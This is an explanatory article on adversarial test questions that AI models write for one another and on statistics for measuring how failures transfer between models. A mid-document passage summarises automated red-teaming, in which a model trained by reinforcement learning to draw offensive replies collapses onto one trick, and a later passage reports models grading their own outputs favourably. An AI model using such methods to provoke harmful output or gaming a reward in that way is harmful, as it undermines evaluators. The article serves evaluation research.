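# Adversarial test questions written by strong AI models, and how well they expose weaknesses in other models

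## Questions written by one model to make another fail

Language models can write test questions, some of which other models get wrong. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took a sentence about the baseball player Joey Votto, "known for his exceptional plate discipline and ability to get on base", and asked how many of its words have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". The answer is zero. "Joey" has "e" as its third letter but ends in "y", while "known" and "on" end in "n" but contain no "e". A child could work this out on paper, but GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the counting questions of this sort that it wrote.

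The Votto question comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*. They collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had failed and asked GPT-4 to describe what the failures had in common. It proposed 14 patterns. The researchers had it write new questions from each pattern, then dropped the patterns whose questions GPT-4 mostly answered correctly. The eight they kept include counting tasks and questions that presuppose something that does not exist. They suspect that the counting failures occur because models read text as tokens, chunks of several letters that hide the spelling.

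An adversarial question is one that someone wrote or selected because they expected some model to answer it wrongly or behave badly on it. The question transfers if it also makes a model fail that it wasn't aimed at.

### Author, target and tested model

Here, the author is the model that writes a question, and the target is the model whose failures guided the writing or selection of that question. A tested model is any model that receives the finished question. One model can fill all three roles, as GPT-4 did in work by Chen and colleagues. They then gave the questions to Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and other models that had no part in writing them.

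The author, the target and the tested model can also be three different models. Suppose model A writes 100 chemistry questions, researchers keep the 30 that model B gets wrong, and model C then misses 12 of those 30. If B is a frontier system and A is a small, cheap one, a headline saying that "a strong model's questions" beat C would be true only in the sense that the questions were aimed at a strong model, since A wrote them. C's 12 misses may be due more to filtering the questions against B than to A's skill at writing them, so a test of A's skill would have to look at all 100.

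Some experiments have no target. The author simply gets an instruction to write something hard.

### From prompt to score

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics contest between models, follows the usual pipeline for questions meant to make another model fail. Each of its 19 models wrote 30 problems and attempted those written by the others.

The first step is to choose a domain. Xu and colleagues spread the problems each model wrote evenly over six branches of mathematics. Models repeat themselves when they aren't given a subject. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a pattern, its questions became similar, so they supplied 30 Wikipedia titles and asked for ten questions on every pairing of title and pattern.

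In *MathDuels*, a model drafts each problem in two steps. It writes a prompt for composing a hard problem in the given domain, then follows that prompt to produce a problem and a reference answer. The answer must be a single mathematical expression, which lets software compare it with a solver's answer.

The author model then hardens the draft by rewriting it to require deeper reasoning. This step adds most of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues reran their four strongest author models with parts of the pipeline switched off. Solvers got 5.1 percent of attempts wrong when the author wrote a problem in a single step, 9.5 percent when it also used a prompt it had written for itself, and 25 percent when hardening was added. Letting solvers run code reduced that last figure only to 21.1 percent, so heavy arithmetic explains little of the difficulty. Even with the full pipeline, about 39 percent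 of the valid problems in the main contest were still solved by every solver, which is one reason many researchers select questions after they are written.

A valid question is well posed and has a correct reference answer. The verifier is the program, model or person that checks this, either before or after the tested models see the question. Chen and colleagues had people write the reference answers, and cut 2,400 drafts to 1,835, before testing other models on the set. In *MathDuels* the verifier is another model, GPT-5.4, which checks a problem only when at least one solver's answer differs from the reference answer. It rejected 11 of 570 problems.

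What remains is scoring. The plainest score is the failure rate, the share of valid questions that a tested model gets wrong. It has a flaw in a contest where models skip their own problems, because the author of the hardest ones never has to face them. *MathDuels* therefore uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives every solver an ability *s* and every problem a difficulty *d*, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

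P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds about 73 percent of the time. A program fits *s* and *d* to all 10,062 recorded attempts together. An author's rating is roughly the average difficulty of its problems, with a penalty for hard problems whose reference answers turned out wrong.

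### Fixed sets and adaptive search

Both projects produce a fixed set of questions that all the tested models get. In an adaptive search, the question-writing model keeps writing new questions for each tested model, using that model's replies.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) introduces a tournament in which two models play 14 rounds, swapping the roles of author and solver after each. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The author must first supply its own solution, and it loses the round if that solution fails when the code runs. Both models receive the puzzles, their own answers and the outcomes from earlier rounds, but not the opponent's private reasoning. An author whose last puzzle was solved easily can therefore try something harder or change the subject.

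Adaptive search works well for finding a particular model's weak spots, since a fixed set contains only questions that somebody thought of beforehand. But it makes models harder to compare, because each one gets different questions. A high failure rate may mean that the tested model is weak, or that the question-writing model happened to find effective questions. To learn whether a question also makes other models fail, researchers have to test it on a second model.

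In many experiments, researchers adapt questions to one target model, keep the ones it gets wrong, and test other models on them unchanged. Researchers did this with human-written questions before they used models to write them.

### From human writers to model authors

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to fool a specific model. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A worker was given a passage and one of these three labels, wrote a statement to fit, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed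 they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither". Other people then checked every statement that had fooled the model, and the researchers discarded those on which the checkers did not agree.

The first round targeted BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT's score of zero on that round's test questions is uninformative, because the researchers had kept only questions that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same training data for the task, is a better test because it had not been the first round's target. It scored 47.6 percent, compared with about 93 percent on an ordinary test of the same task and 33 percent for guessing, so the questions exposed weaknesses that were not specific to BERT.

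The questions became harder to write as Nie and colleagues strengthened the target model after each round. Between the first and second rounds, the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4, and the average time for one verified question rose from about 200 seconds to about 355.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into an ongoing web platform that covered question answering, sentiment and hate speech as well as inference. They considered an example good if the target model got it wrong but another person would get it right. They argued that fixed benchmarks had become a poor guide to models' abilities, because models with superhuman scores still failed simple challenge examples. They also worried that questions written against one model would fit that model too closely, and for their next round of inference questions they used two models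 with different architectures as joint targets.

Writing attacks by hand is expensive, which limits their number and variety. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human writers with a model. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its harmful behaviour before the public does. Gopher, a large DeepMind model, wrote questions, and a chatbot built on Gopher replied to them. A smaller model, trained as a classifier, then labelled each reply as offensive or not.

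That changed what counts as failure. In a knowledge or reasoning test, the tested model fails by giving a wrong answer, which can be checked against a reference answer. An innocent question such as "If you were invisible, what would you do?" has no right answer, and the model fails if its reply is offensive. Safety questions therefore need a judge of behaviour instead of an answer key. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Mistakes by the judge distort this score, much as a wrong answer key distorts exam results. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms and, worse, miss whole kinds of failure.

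The invisibility question also shows that a model rewarded only for making another model fail can end up repeating one trick. Half a million questions generated from a simple prompt drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for offensive replies, the rate passed 40 percent in the most aggressive setting, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Less aggressive settings kept the questions more varied but drew fewer offensive replies.

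Researchers also continued to use human attackers. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks by human red-teamers. They found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types they tested did not.

### Why the writing is passing to models

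Models now quickly reach high scores on fixed benchmarks, even those written by experts. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the top tier. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88 percent the same year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, Epoch AI announced in *AI in math* a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August. Using unsolved problems is one way to keep a test difficult, but they are in short supply and have no answer key.

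Expert questions are also expensive. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects, Scale AI lists nearly 1,000 expert contributors and a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Frontier models then gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). Henniger and Poesia report that their entire 18-model tournament cost about $2,400. About one puzzle in six was both valid and too hard for its solver, which works out to less than $4 for each of those puzzles. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a Python puzzle can be checked by running the code, whereas a question about history or medicine needs someone who knows the answer.

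In both *MathDuels* and *The Token Games*, models set problems for each other, an idea taken from a 1535 contest between Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior. Each man deposited thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. With this format, a stronger new model can contribute harder problems, so the test need not have a ceiling.

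It is not yet clear whether model-written tests will last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer reliably separate the top models. This was already true of 43 percent of the benchmarks less than two years old. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. Fully synthetic benchmarks also seemed to hold up, but they were so new that Akhtar and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

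## How transfer between models is measured

Researchers measure transfer by giving the same questions to at least two models and recording which ones each model fails. Suppose models A and B are given 1,000 valid questions, chosen without either model in mind. A fails 200 of them, and B fails 300, including 150 that A also fails.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 150 | 50 | 200 |
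| A succeeds | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

### Failure rate, transfer rate and lift

A's failure rate, or P(A fails), is 200 / 1,000, which makes 20 percent, and B's is 30 percent. The transfer rate from A to B is the share of A's failures that B also fails. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

transfer rate from A to B = P(B fails | A fails) = 150 / 200 = 75 percent

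In the other direction it is 150 / 300, or 50 percent.

Whether 75 percent is a lot depends on how often B fails anyway. If B failed 75 percent of everything, the questions that defeated A would be no harder for B than any others. The transfer rate therefore needs a baseline failure rate next to it, which is how often a model fails comparable questions that nobody selected for anyone's failure. In this example the whole pool supplies the baseline, which is 30 percent for B and 20 percent for A. Dividing by it gives the lift:

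lift from A to B = transfer rate / B's baseline failure rate = 75 / 30 = 2.5

lift from B to A = 50 / 20 = 2.5

The lift is 2.5, meaning that B is two and a half times as likely to fail a question that A failed as a question picked at random. A lift of 1 would mean that A's failures don't help predict B's, and a lift below 1 would mean that the two models tend to fail different questions.

Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline, because a transfer rate can't exceed 100 percent. For B, the limit is 3.3. A weak model that fails 80 percent of comparable questions can't show a lift above 1.25, even if it fails every question that A failed. A low lift for a weak model and a high lift for a strong one may therefore reflect the same degree of overlap. Publishing all four counts in the table is safest, since readers can compute any of these measures from them.

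### An asymmetry that comes from arithmetic

In the example, A is the stronger model, and its failures transfer to B better than B's transfer to A. It is tempting to read this as a discovery about strong models: whatever defeats them must be deeply hard, while weak models stumble over things that trouble nobody else. But the pattern follows from the definitions. Both transfer rates have the same numerator, the 150 questions that both models failed, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other:

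transfer rate from A to B / transfer rate from B to A = (150 / 200) / (150 / 300) = 300 / 200 = 1.5

When two models answer the same pool of questions, the ratio of their transfer rates equals the ratio of their failure rates. As long as they share at least one failure, the model that fails less often has the higher transfer rate, even if the two models' failures are unrelated. If A and B failed independently and at random, A on 20 percent of questions and B on 30 percent, they would both fail about 60 of every 1,000 questions. The transfer rate would be 30 percent from A to B and 20 percent from B to A, a ratio of 1.5, which is also the ratio of B's failure rate to A's.

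Lift does not have this asymmetry, as its formula makes plain when written out in full:

lift = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails)) = 0.15 / (0.20 × 0.30) = 2.5

Lift can distinguish the two coins (lift 1) from the two models (lift 2.5), which the ratio of transfer rates can't do. But lift stays the same when A and B are swapped, so on a shared pool it can't show whether transfer is stronger from A to B or from B to A.

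Comparing transfer from model A to model B with transfer from B to A is informative only when the two directions use different questions, for instance one set written against A and another against B. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) had a model write new questions against each of several targets, kept those the target got wrong, and tried them on the other models. Questions aimed at strong targets generally carried over to weaker models. OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception. It did well on benchmarks, but the forecasting questions aimed at it were easier for other models than questions aimed at much weaker targets. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini is a poor forecaster. That would fit the way transfer is calculated, in which the "stronger" model is the one that fails less often on the questions used, whatever its general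 reputation.

Researchers still need a baseline when each target model has its own question set. If the question-writing model produces much the same candidate questions for every target, keeping the ones each target fails is close to sampling from one shared pool, and the built-in asymmetry returns. To rule this out, they also need to run the tested models on the discarded candidates.

### From two models to a matrix

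With more than two models, researchers usually set out the rates as a matrix. Each row stands for the author or the target of a set of questions, and each column for a tested model. For the running example, with the baseline on top, the matrix of targets looks like this:

| Questions | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20% | 30% |
| The 200 that A failed | 100% | 75% |
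| The 300 that B failed | 50% | 100% |

The lift is a cell's value divided by the value of the top cell in its column. The two cells of 100 percent contain no information, because A's failures are by definition the questions A failed.

In a larger matrix, high failure rates across a whole row mean that the questions are hard, and high failure rates down a whole column mean that the tested model is weak. Cells that stand out from both their row and their column are the interesting ones, because neither the questions' overall difficulty nor the model's overall weakness explains them.

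One model's score on one author's questions can be misleading without other models' scores on the same questions, as a test about wine shows. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 questions. Models from five families wrote multiple-choice questions from documented facts, and some other questions came from fixed templates. Khudov took each tested model's accuracy on questions written by its own family and subtracted its accuracy on all the others. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 percentage points higher on Anthropic's questions, and OpenAI's models showed no difference. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on Google's questions, but the full matrix of question writers and tested models shows that those questions were harder for every model. Anthropic's questions were unusually easy only for Anthropic's own models, which Khudov attributes to a leftover trace of the style of the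 model that wrote the questions.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

The Rasch model, with its one ability for each solver and one difficulty for each question, can summarize such a matrix. Its natural units are hard to picture, so in *MathDuels* Xu and colleagues converted them to the Elo scale familiar from chess. One unit of ability or difficulty becomes 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, and the formula for the chance of a correct answer turns into

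P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((question's rating − solver's rating) / 400))

A solver rated 400 points above a question has ten-to-one odds of solving it. Only differences between ratings matter, so researchers have to set one rating by hand. *MathDuels* set the ability of Grok 4.1 Fast at 1500, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2214.

Gemini's rating is 114 points higher than that of a question rated 2100, so its chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + 10^(−114/400)), or about 66 percent. Grok's rating is 600 points lower than the question's, so its chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 3 percent. One failure on this question is therefore unremarkable for either model, but a correct answer from Grok would be surprising.

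The main use of the Rasch model in studying transfer is to predict how much two models' failures would overlap if only question difficulty mattered. The Rasch model assumes that, for questions of the same difficulty, one solver's result is independent of another's. When questions vary in difficulty, failures still cluster on the same ones, because hard questions are hard for every solver.

Differences in difficulty alone can produce every number in the running example. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions are so easy that neither model fails them, and that the other 400 are hard and equally difficult. On the hard questions, A fails half the time and B three quarters of the time, independently. Then A fails 200, B fails 300, and both fail 400 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 150. The lift is 2.5, even though A and B share no weakness except that both fail more often on hard questions. On the Elo scale, the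 hard questions are rated exactly at A's level and about 190 points above B's.

This is why the definition of the baseline failure rate includes the word "comparable." The lift is 2.5 if the baseline comes from all 1,000 questions, but only 1 if it comes from the 400 hard ones, because B fails 75 percent of those anyway. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how well A's failures pick out questions that B will fail, and the second measures whether A and B share anything more specific than limited ability. To separate the two, a researcher can estimate each question's difficulty from other models' results, calculate how many joint failures to expect from A and B at those difficulties, and check whether the actual count is higher.

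The Rasch model is crude because it gives each AI model a single ability score. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, the formula's predictions will be wrong on both subjects. These errors are useful to someone looking for specific weaknesses, since they show which questions to examine. Questions that every model solves or every model fails are harder to rate. The results put no limit on how easy or hard such a question might be, so its fitted difficulty would go to infinity. Xu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty for extreme values, so the rating of a question nobody solved depends partly on the size of the penalty they chose.

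### What selection does to a comparison

The question pool so far has been neutral between A and B, but an adversarial set usually isn't, because it is built from one model's failures. Suppose A and B are equally good models that each fail 30 percent of questions, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 questions, A fails 300, and a researcher keeps those as a "hard" test. A scores 0 percent on this test because it contains only questions A failed, while B fails its usual 30 percent and scores 70 percent.

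Selection can also reverse a ranking. In the running example, A is the better model, with 80 percent correct against B's 70. But on the 200 questions that A failed, B scores 25 percent and A scores zero. BERT scored zero on the first round of *Adversarial NLI* for the same reason.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the first thorough measurement of this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used BERT, RoBERTa and other models of that generation, all tiny by current standards. Their filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a target model's representations of the questions, using a random part of the data for each, and removes the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly. They filtered four existing tests this way, once for each of 18 target models, and then ran all 18 models on each filtered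 version.

The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, and filtering with stronger targets left harder questions. On one inference test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest target, none scored above 45 percent, where guessing gives 33. The ranking of the models also changed with the target. Part of that may be noise, because when every model is close to guessing, a few lucky answers can move one several places. But models also ranked lower on tests filtered with themselves as the target, which luck doesn't explain. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places, and none rose.

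The same thing happened with questions written by people. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, whose questions were written to fool RoBERTa, most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance, which can only come from how the questions were chosen. Phang and colleagues advised researchers to test a wide range of models and never to judge a set's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. They also found that sets built against stronger models contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, and they could not tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

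Benchmark builders now often use a panel of models instead of a single target, and drop questions that too many members answer correctly. This weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that taking part in such a vote can never raise a model's score if the same answers are used for the vote and the score. The proof relies on the questions where one model's vote determines whether the question is kept. For example, suppose a panel of four keeps a question when fewer than half of its members solve it, and exactly one member other than A has solved it. The question is kept if A fails and dropped if A succeeds, because A's success would bring the number of solvers to two. Whenever A's vote is decisive, it therefore keeps a question A got wrong or removes one A got right.

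Retesting the panel members with a slightly different prompt does not necessarily remove this penalty. On the programming test BigCodeBench, Li found that the penalty carried over to answers the members gave in another prompt format, which was not used in the vote. The penalty can also affect models related to the panel members. When half the panel came from one model family, other models in that family did slightly worse than they did with a more varied panel.

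These effects are smaller than those from 2021 and may not matter much for the comparisons people care about most. Li also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder edition of a well-known knowledge test. Its makers had filtered the original questions with a panel of models in which descendants of Llama 2 had half the votes. The filtering changed model rankings more than a matched selection of equally hard questions would have, but mainly among those descendants and among models scoring close to chance. Li could not establish any reversal in rank among the panel models and the systems unrelated to them.

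One remedy is to select questions with one group of models and score a different group. Li describes earlier work in which researchers chose questions using the answers of models from half of the developers, then scored the models from the other half. Overall rankings barely changed, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did with randomly drawn questions. A small lead on an adversarial set is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when neither model was used to build the set.

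### Tests that favor their author

A model scores lower on questions written to target it, but it tends to score higher on tests it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025; not the *MathDuels* group), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated one another's texts into English, and graded the translations. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked first when it had both written the texts and graded the translations.

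Some of that advantage comes from favoritism in grading. When a separate scoring program did the grading, the models' advantage on their own texts shrank from 0.55 places in the three-way ranking to 0.09 for Claude, and from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1. The rest came from the texts themselves. Each model's texts resembled one another even on different topics, and about a fifth of Gemini's were badly repetitive. The models also translated their own garbled text better than their rivals did. The models write these languages poorly, so the effect may be smaller in others. In widely used languages, all three translated almost perfectly, which left little bias to measure.

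In a test with an answer key, the key is the larger problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, then gave every test to all seven. To stop a hard or easy test from distorting the comparison, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the group

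self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

A model that scores 5 percent above the group's average on a human-written test and 15 percent above it on a test it wrote itself has a self-bias of 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. Because every score is relative to the group's average, a model doesn't seem biased against itself just because its family's questions are hard, as happened in the wine results. The measure does depend on a human-written test that the models haven't seen in training. Some models appeared to have seen the questions, which inflated their scores on that test and made their self-bias look negative.

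Yuan and colleagues traced about two thirds of the bias in mathematics, and four fifths in language understanding, to errors in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so it gets credit for a wrong answer, while a rival that answers correctly is marked wrong. This is a particular problem for measuring transfer, because each false failure counts as a success for the model that wrote the question, and if several rivals answer correctly, the question appears to transfer well. Errors in the key are a less likely explanation for the gap in the wine test, where the answers came from documented facts.

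When the same model is both author and target, as GPT-4 was in the work by Chen and colleagues, writing the questions raises its score, but selecting questions that are hard for it lowers the score. The score alone isn't enough to determine the size of either effect. The cleanest solution is to leave that model's cell out of the matrix and compare only models that were neither author nor target.

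### One failure may be chance

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. The formulas above don't account for this variation, because they treat "A fails this question" as a fixed fact.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models do tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The top five models got between 96 and 98 percent of the prompts right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to get every variant in a group right on every repeat. Given four tries, all five could solve every group, so almost all of their failures were on tasks they could sometimes do. Weaker models were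 much less consistent, and the largest gap between a model's best performance and its reliable performance was 80 percentage points.

A filter that keeps any question a model failed even once will pick up many of these slips. Kelly and colleagues built their groups around prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which gives each prompt up to 20 chances to qualify. If every model failed a prompt at random 3 percent of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 percent. This filter is reasonable for a study of reliability, which is concerned with occasional failures, but in a study of transfer it would fill the set with questions that the target usually answers correctly.

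Such slips usually make transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose researchers give A its 200 failed questions again and it gets 50 right. If A failed those 50 the first time purely by chance, and B fails questions of that sort at its ordinary rate of 30 percent, then about 15 of B's 150 shared failures come from this group. The other 135 are among the 150 questions that A failed twice, so the transfer rate for those is 90 percent, compared with 75 percent for all 200.

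The second attempt also shows how often A again fails the questions it failed the first time, here 75 percent. That rate is a better baseline for B than the 100 percent in the matrix. If B fails A's questions about as often as A does on a retry, little about them was specific to A.

With the randomness turned down, a model may give the same wrong answer every time because of one unlucky phrase, and then get a reworded version right. Repeating the question word for word wouldn't reveal this, so the variants in *Humanity’s First Exam* matter as much as the repeats. A failure that persists across both new attempts and new wording is much better evidence of a weakness.

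### How many questions are enough

Many claims of transfer rest on few questions. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, for instance, tried 15 prompts on a second model and reported that "a substantial fraction" transferred, without giving a rate. Even an exact rate from 15 questions would leave a lot open. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a tested model fails a share p of n questions, the 95 percent interval runs between the two values of

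(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Failures by B among A's failures | Transfer rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 15 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

If model B fails 11 of 15 questions, its true failure rate on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 50 to about 90 percent. With a baseline of 30 percent, the lift could then be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0, even if the baseline is exact. Measuring a transfer rate near 75 percent to within five points either way takes about 290 questions that the first model failed. If that model fails 20 percent of the questions it gets, finding those 290 requires writing about 1,450 valid questions.

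The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions written by models often aren't. A model that has found a trick will use it again, as the red-teaming model in the work by Perez and colleagues did with the word "invisible". Statisticians correct for this by using a smaller sample size in the formula. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions count as about n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. Sixty questions in 15 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 24. If all four variants in each group always succeed or fail together, the sixty questions count as 15.

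Scoring models only on the questions where they differ makes a small sample look more decisive without adding information. Li describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in which careful statistical tests could not distinguish any two neighboring entries in the top thirty. Rescoring those entries on only the bugs that some but not all of the top twenty had fixed spread the scores further apart and swapped three neighboring pairs, but the tests still couldn't distinguish any of them.

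## Whether better solvers write harder questions

Models that are better at solving problems mostly write harder ones too. The best evidence comes from *MathDuels* and *The Token Games*, because every model in those contests both writes and solves problems. But the relationship is loose, and some of the exceptions are among the strongest models, which people would be most likely to pick to write a test.

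### Solving and writing mathematics

*MathDuels* had 19 entrants but only 15 models, because four models entered at both high and low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *MathDuels* prompted each entrant to write difficult problems for a competition and let it choose the style and strategy. Each of the 559 valid problems went to the 18 entrants that hadn't written it, and the ratings are based on the resulting 10,062 attempts.

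GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all at high effort, were the three best solvers and wrote the three hardest sets of problems. Across all 19 entrants, the rank correlation between solver rating and author rating is 0.59, calculated here from the published leaderboard, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. With so few entrants, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, and even that is too narrow because two entries from the same model aren't independent.

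Two entrants account for more than half of the mismatch. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last as a solver and eighth as an author. Without these two, the correlation would be 0.79. There is no good reason to exclude them, but the increase shows how much the result depends on which models entered.

In the middle of the table, solver rating barely predicts author rating. Seven entrants had nearly equal solver ratings, between 1922 and 1972, but their author ratings ranged from 1020 for Grok 4.20 to 1401 for Gemini 3 Flash at high effort. Some of that spread must be luck, because each author wrote only 30 problems and about 39 percent of all valid problems defeated no solver. One author may have written a few more of these problems than another by chance.

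Luck may also have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro rank above GPT-5.4 as an author. GPT-5.4 was slightly the better solver, at 2268 to 2214, but Gemini's author rating was 151 points higher, at 1624 to 1473. Solvers failed 37 percent of their attempts at Gemini's problems, the highest figure for any author. Xu and colleagues give 95 percent intervals for a combined rating, the average of the solver and author ratings. For these two models, the intervals are about 140 and 180 points wide and overlap.

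Grok 4.20's last place is harder to attribute to chance, and the problems it wrote help explain it. One asked for the degree of a number field built from a 91st root of unity. Standard formulas give 3 and 6 for the two parts, the answer is their product, 18, and every solver found it. Gemini's problem from the same branch of algebra asked how many groups of order 2024 have all their elements of odd order in the commutator subgroup. A solver has to work out what that condition implies about the group's structure before calculating anything, and fewer than half of the solvers reached the answer, 15.

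The writing procedure may have widened the gap between authors. Most of the difficulty came from the final hardening step, but Xu and colleagues measured its effect only for their four strongest authors. Nobody knows whether a weak author gains as much from revising its own draft. If it doesn't, the author rating partly measures skill at revision. Letting the authors run code while they wrote barely increased the difficulty of their problems.

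### Puzzles that a computer can check

Henniger and Poesia collected far more data for each author. Their revised tournament had 18 entrants, again including two models entered at two levels of effort. Every entrant met every other six times, writing first in three of those duels, for 918 duels of 14 rounds each. Each entrant therefore wrote puzzles in 714 rounds and tried to solve its opponents' puzzles in another 714. The author wins a round if its own solution to the Python puzzle works and the opponent's doesn't.

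Authors won about 16 percent of rounds. In 28 percent their own solution failed, and in the remaining 56 percent the opponent solved the puzzle. Sometimes the opponent found a shortcut. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote an RSA encryption puzzle that was supposed to require some number theory, but GPT-5.5 noticed that the number 1 satisfied it.

The best authors won far more than 16 percent of their rounds. GPT-5.4 won 60.4 percent of its rounds as author, GPT-5.5 won 38.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 33.8 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8 percent, and GPT-4o, the oldest model, won one of its 714 rounds. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also the two best solvers, solving 98.9 and 97.6 percent of their opponents' valid puzzles, while GPT-4o was the worst, solving 20.8 percent. Across all the models, the rank correlation between solving and winning as author was 0.81. In an earlier version of the tournament,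 with ten mostly older models, it was 0.85.

Part of that correlation comes from the rule that authors must solve their own puzzles. A weak solver loses many rounds because its sample solution is wrong, however hard the puzzle is. Qwen3 Coder lost 95 percent of its rounds as author this way. The share of an author's valid puzzles that opponents failed is a fairer measure of difficulty. On that measure, the correlation with solving falls to 0.72 (again calculated here from the published results), which is closer to the *MathDuels* figure, which also leaves out invalid problems.

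A second, smaller distortion is that a model's score as a solver covers only its opponents' puzzles, so GPT-5.4's score leaves out the hardest set in the tournament, its own. Its opponents failed an average of about 25 of those puzzles each. If GPT-5.4 had also failed 25 of them, it would still have been the second-best solver.

A more serious limit is that the 0.81 correlation depends heavily on the weak entrants, which were bad at both solving and writing questions. Among the ten best solvers, the correlation between solving and winning as author is only 0.31. The same calculation for *MathDuels* gives 0.66, but ten entrants are too few to tell whether the two contests really differ. The correlation for the whole field mostly reflects the difference between frontier models and much weaker ones, so someone choosing between two frontier models to write a test can't rely on it.

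Results from outside the tournament support the general rule. Henniger and Poesia compared the models' ratings as authors with their scores on five existing benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.84 for ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The models' ratings as solvers correlated with the same scores at 0.68 to 0.90. None of the contestants wrote the benchmark tasks, so the rules of the duels can't have produced the agreement. The samples are small again, with 13 to 17 models for each benchmark, and the interval for Humanity's Last Exam runs from 0.24 to 0.91.

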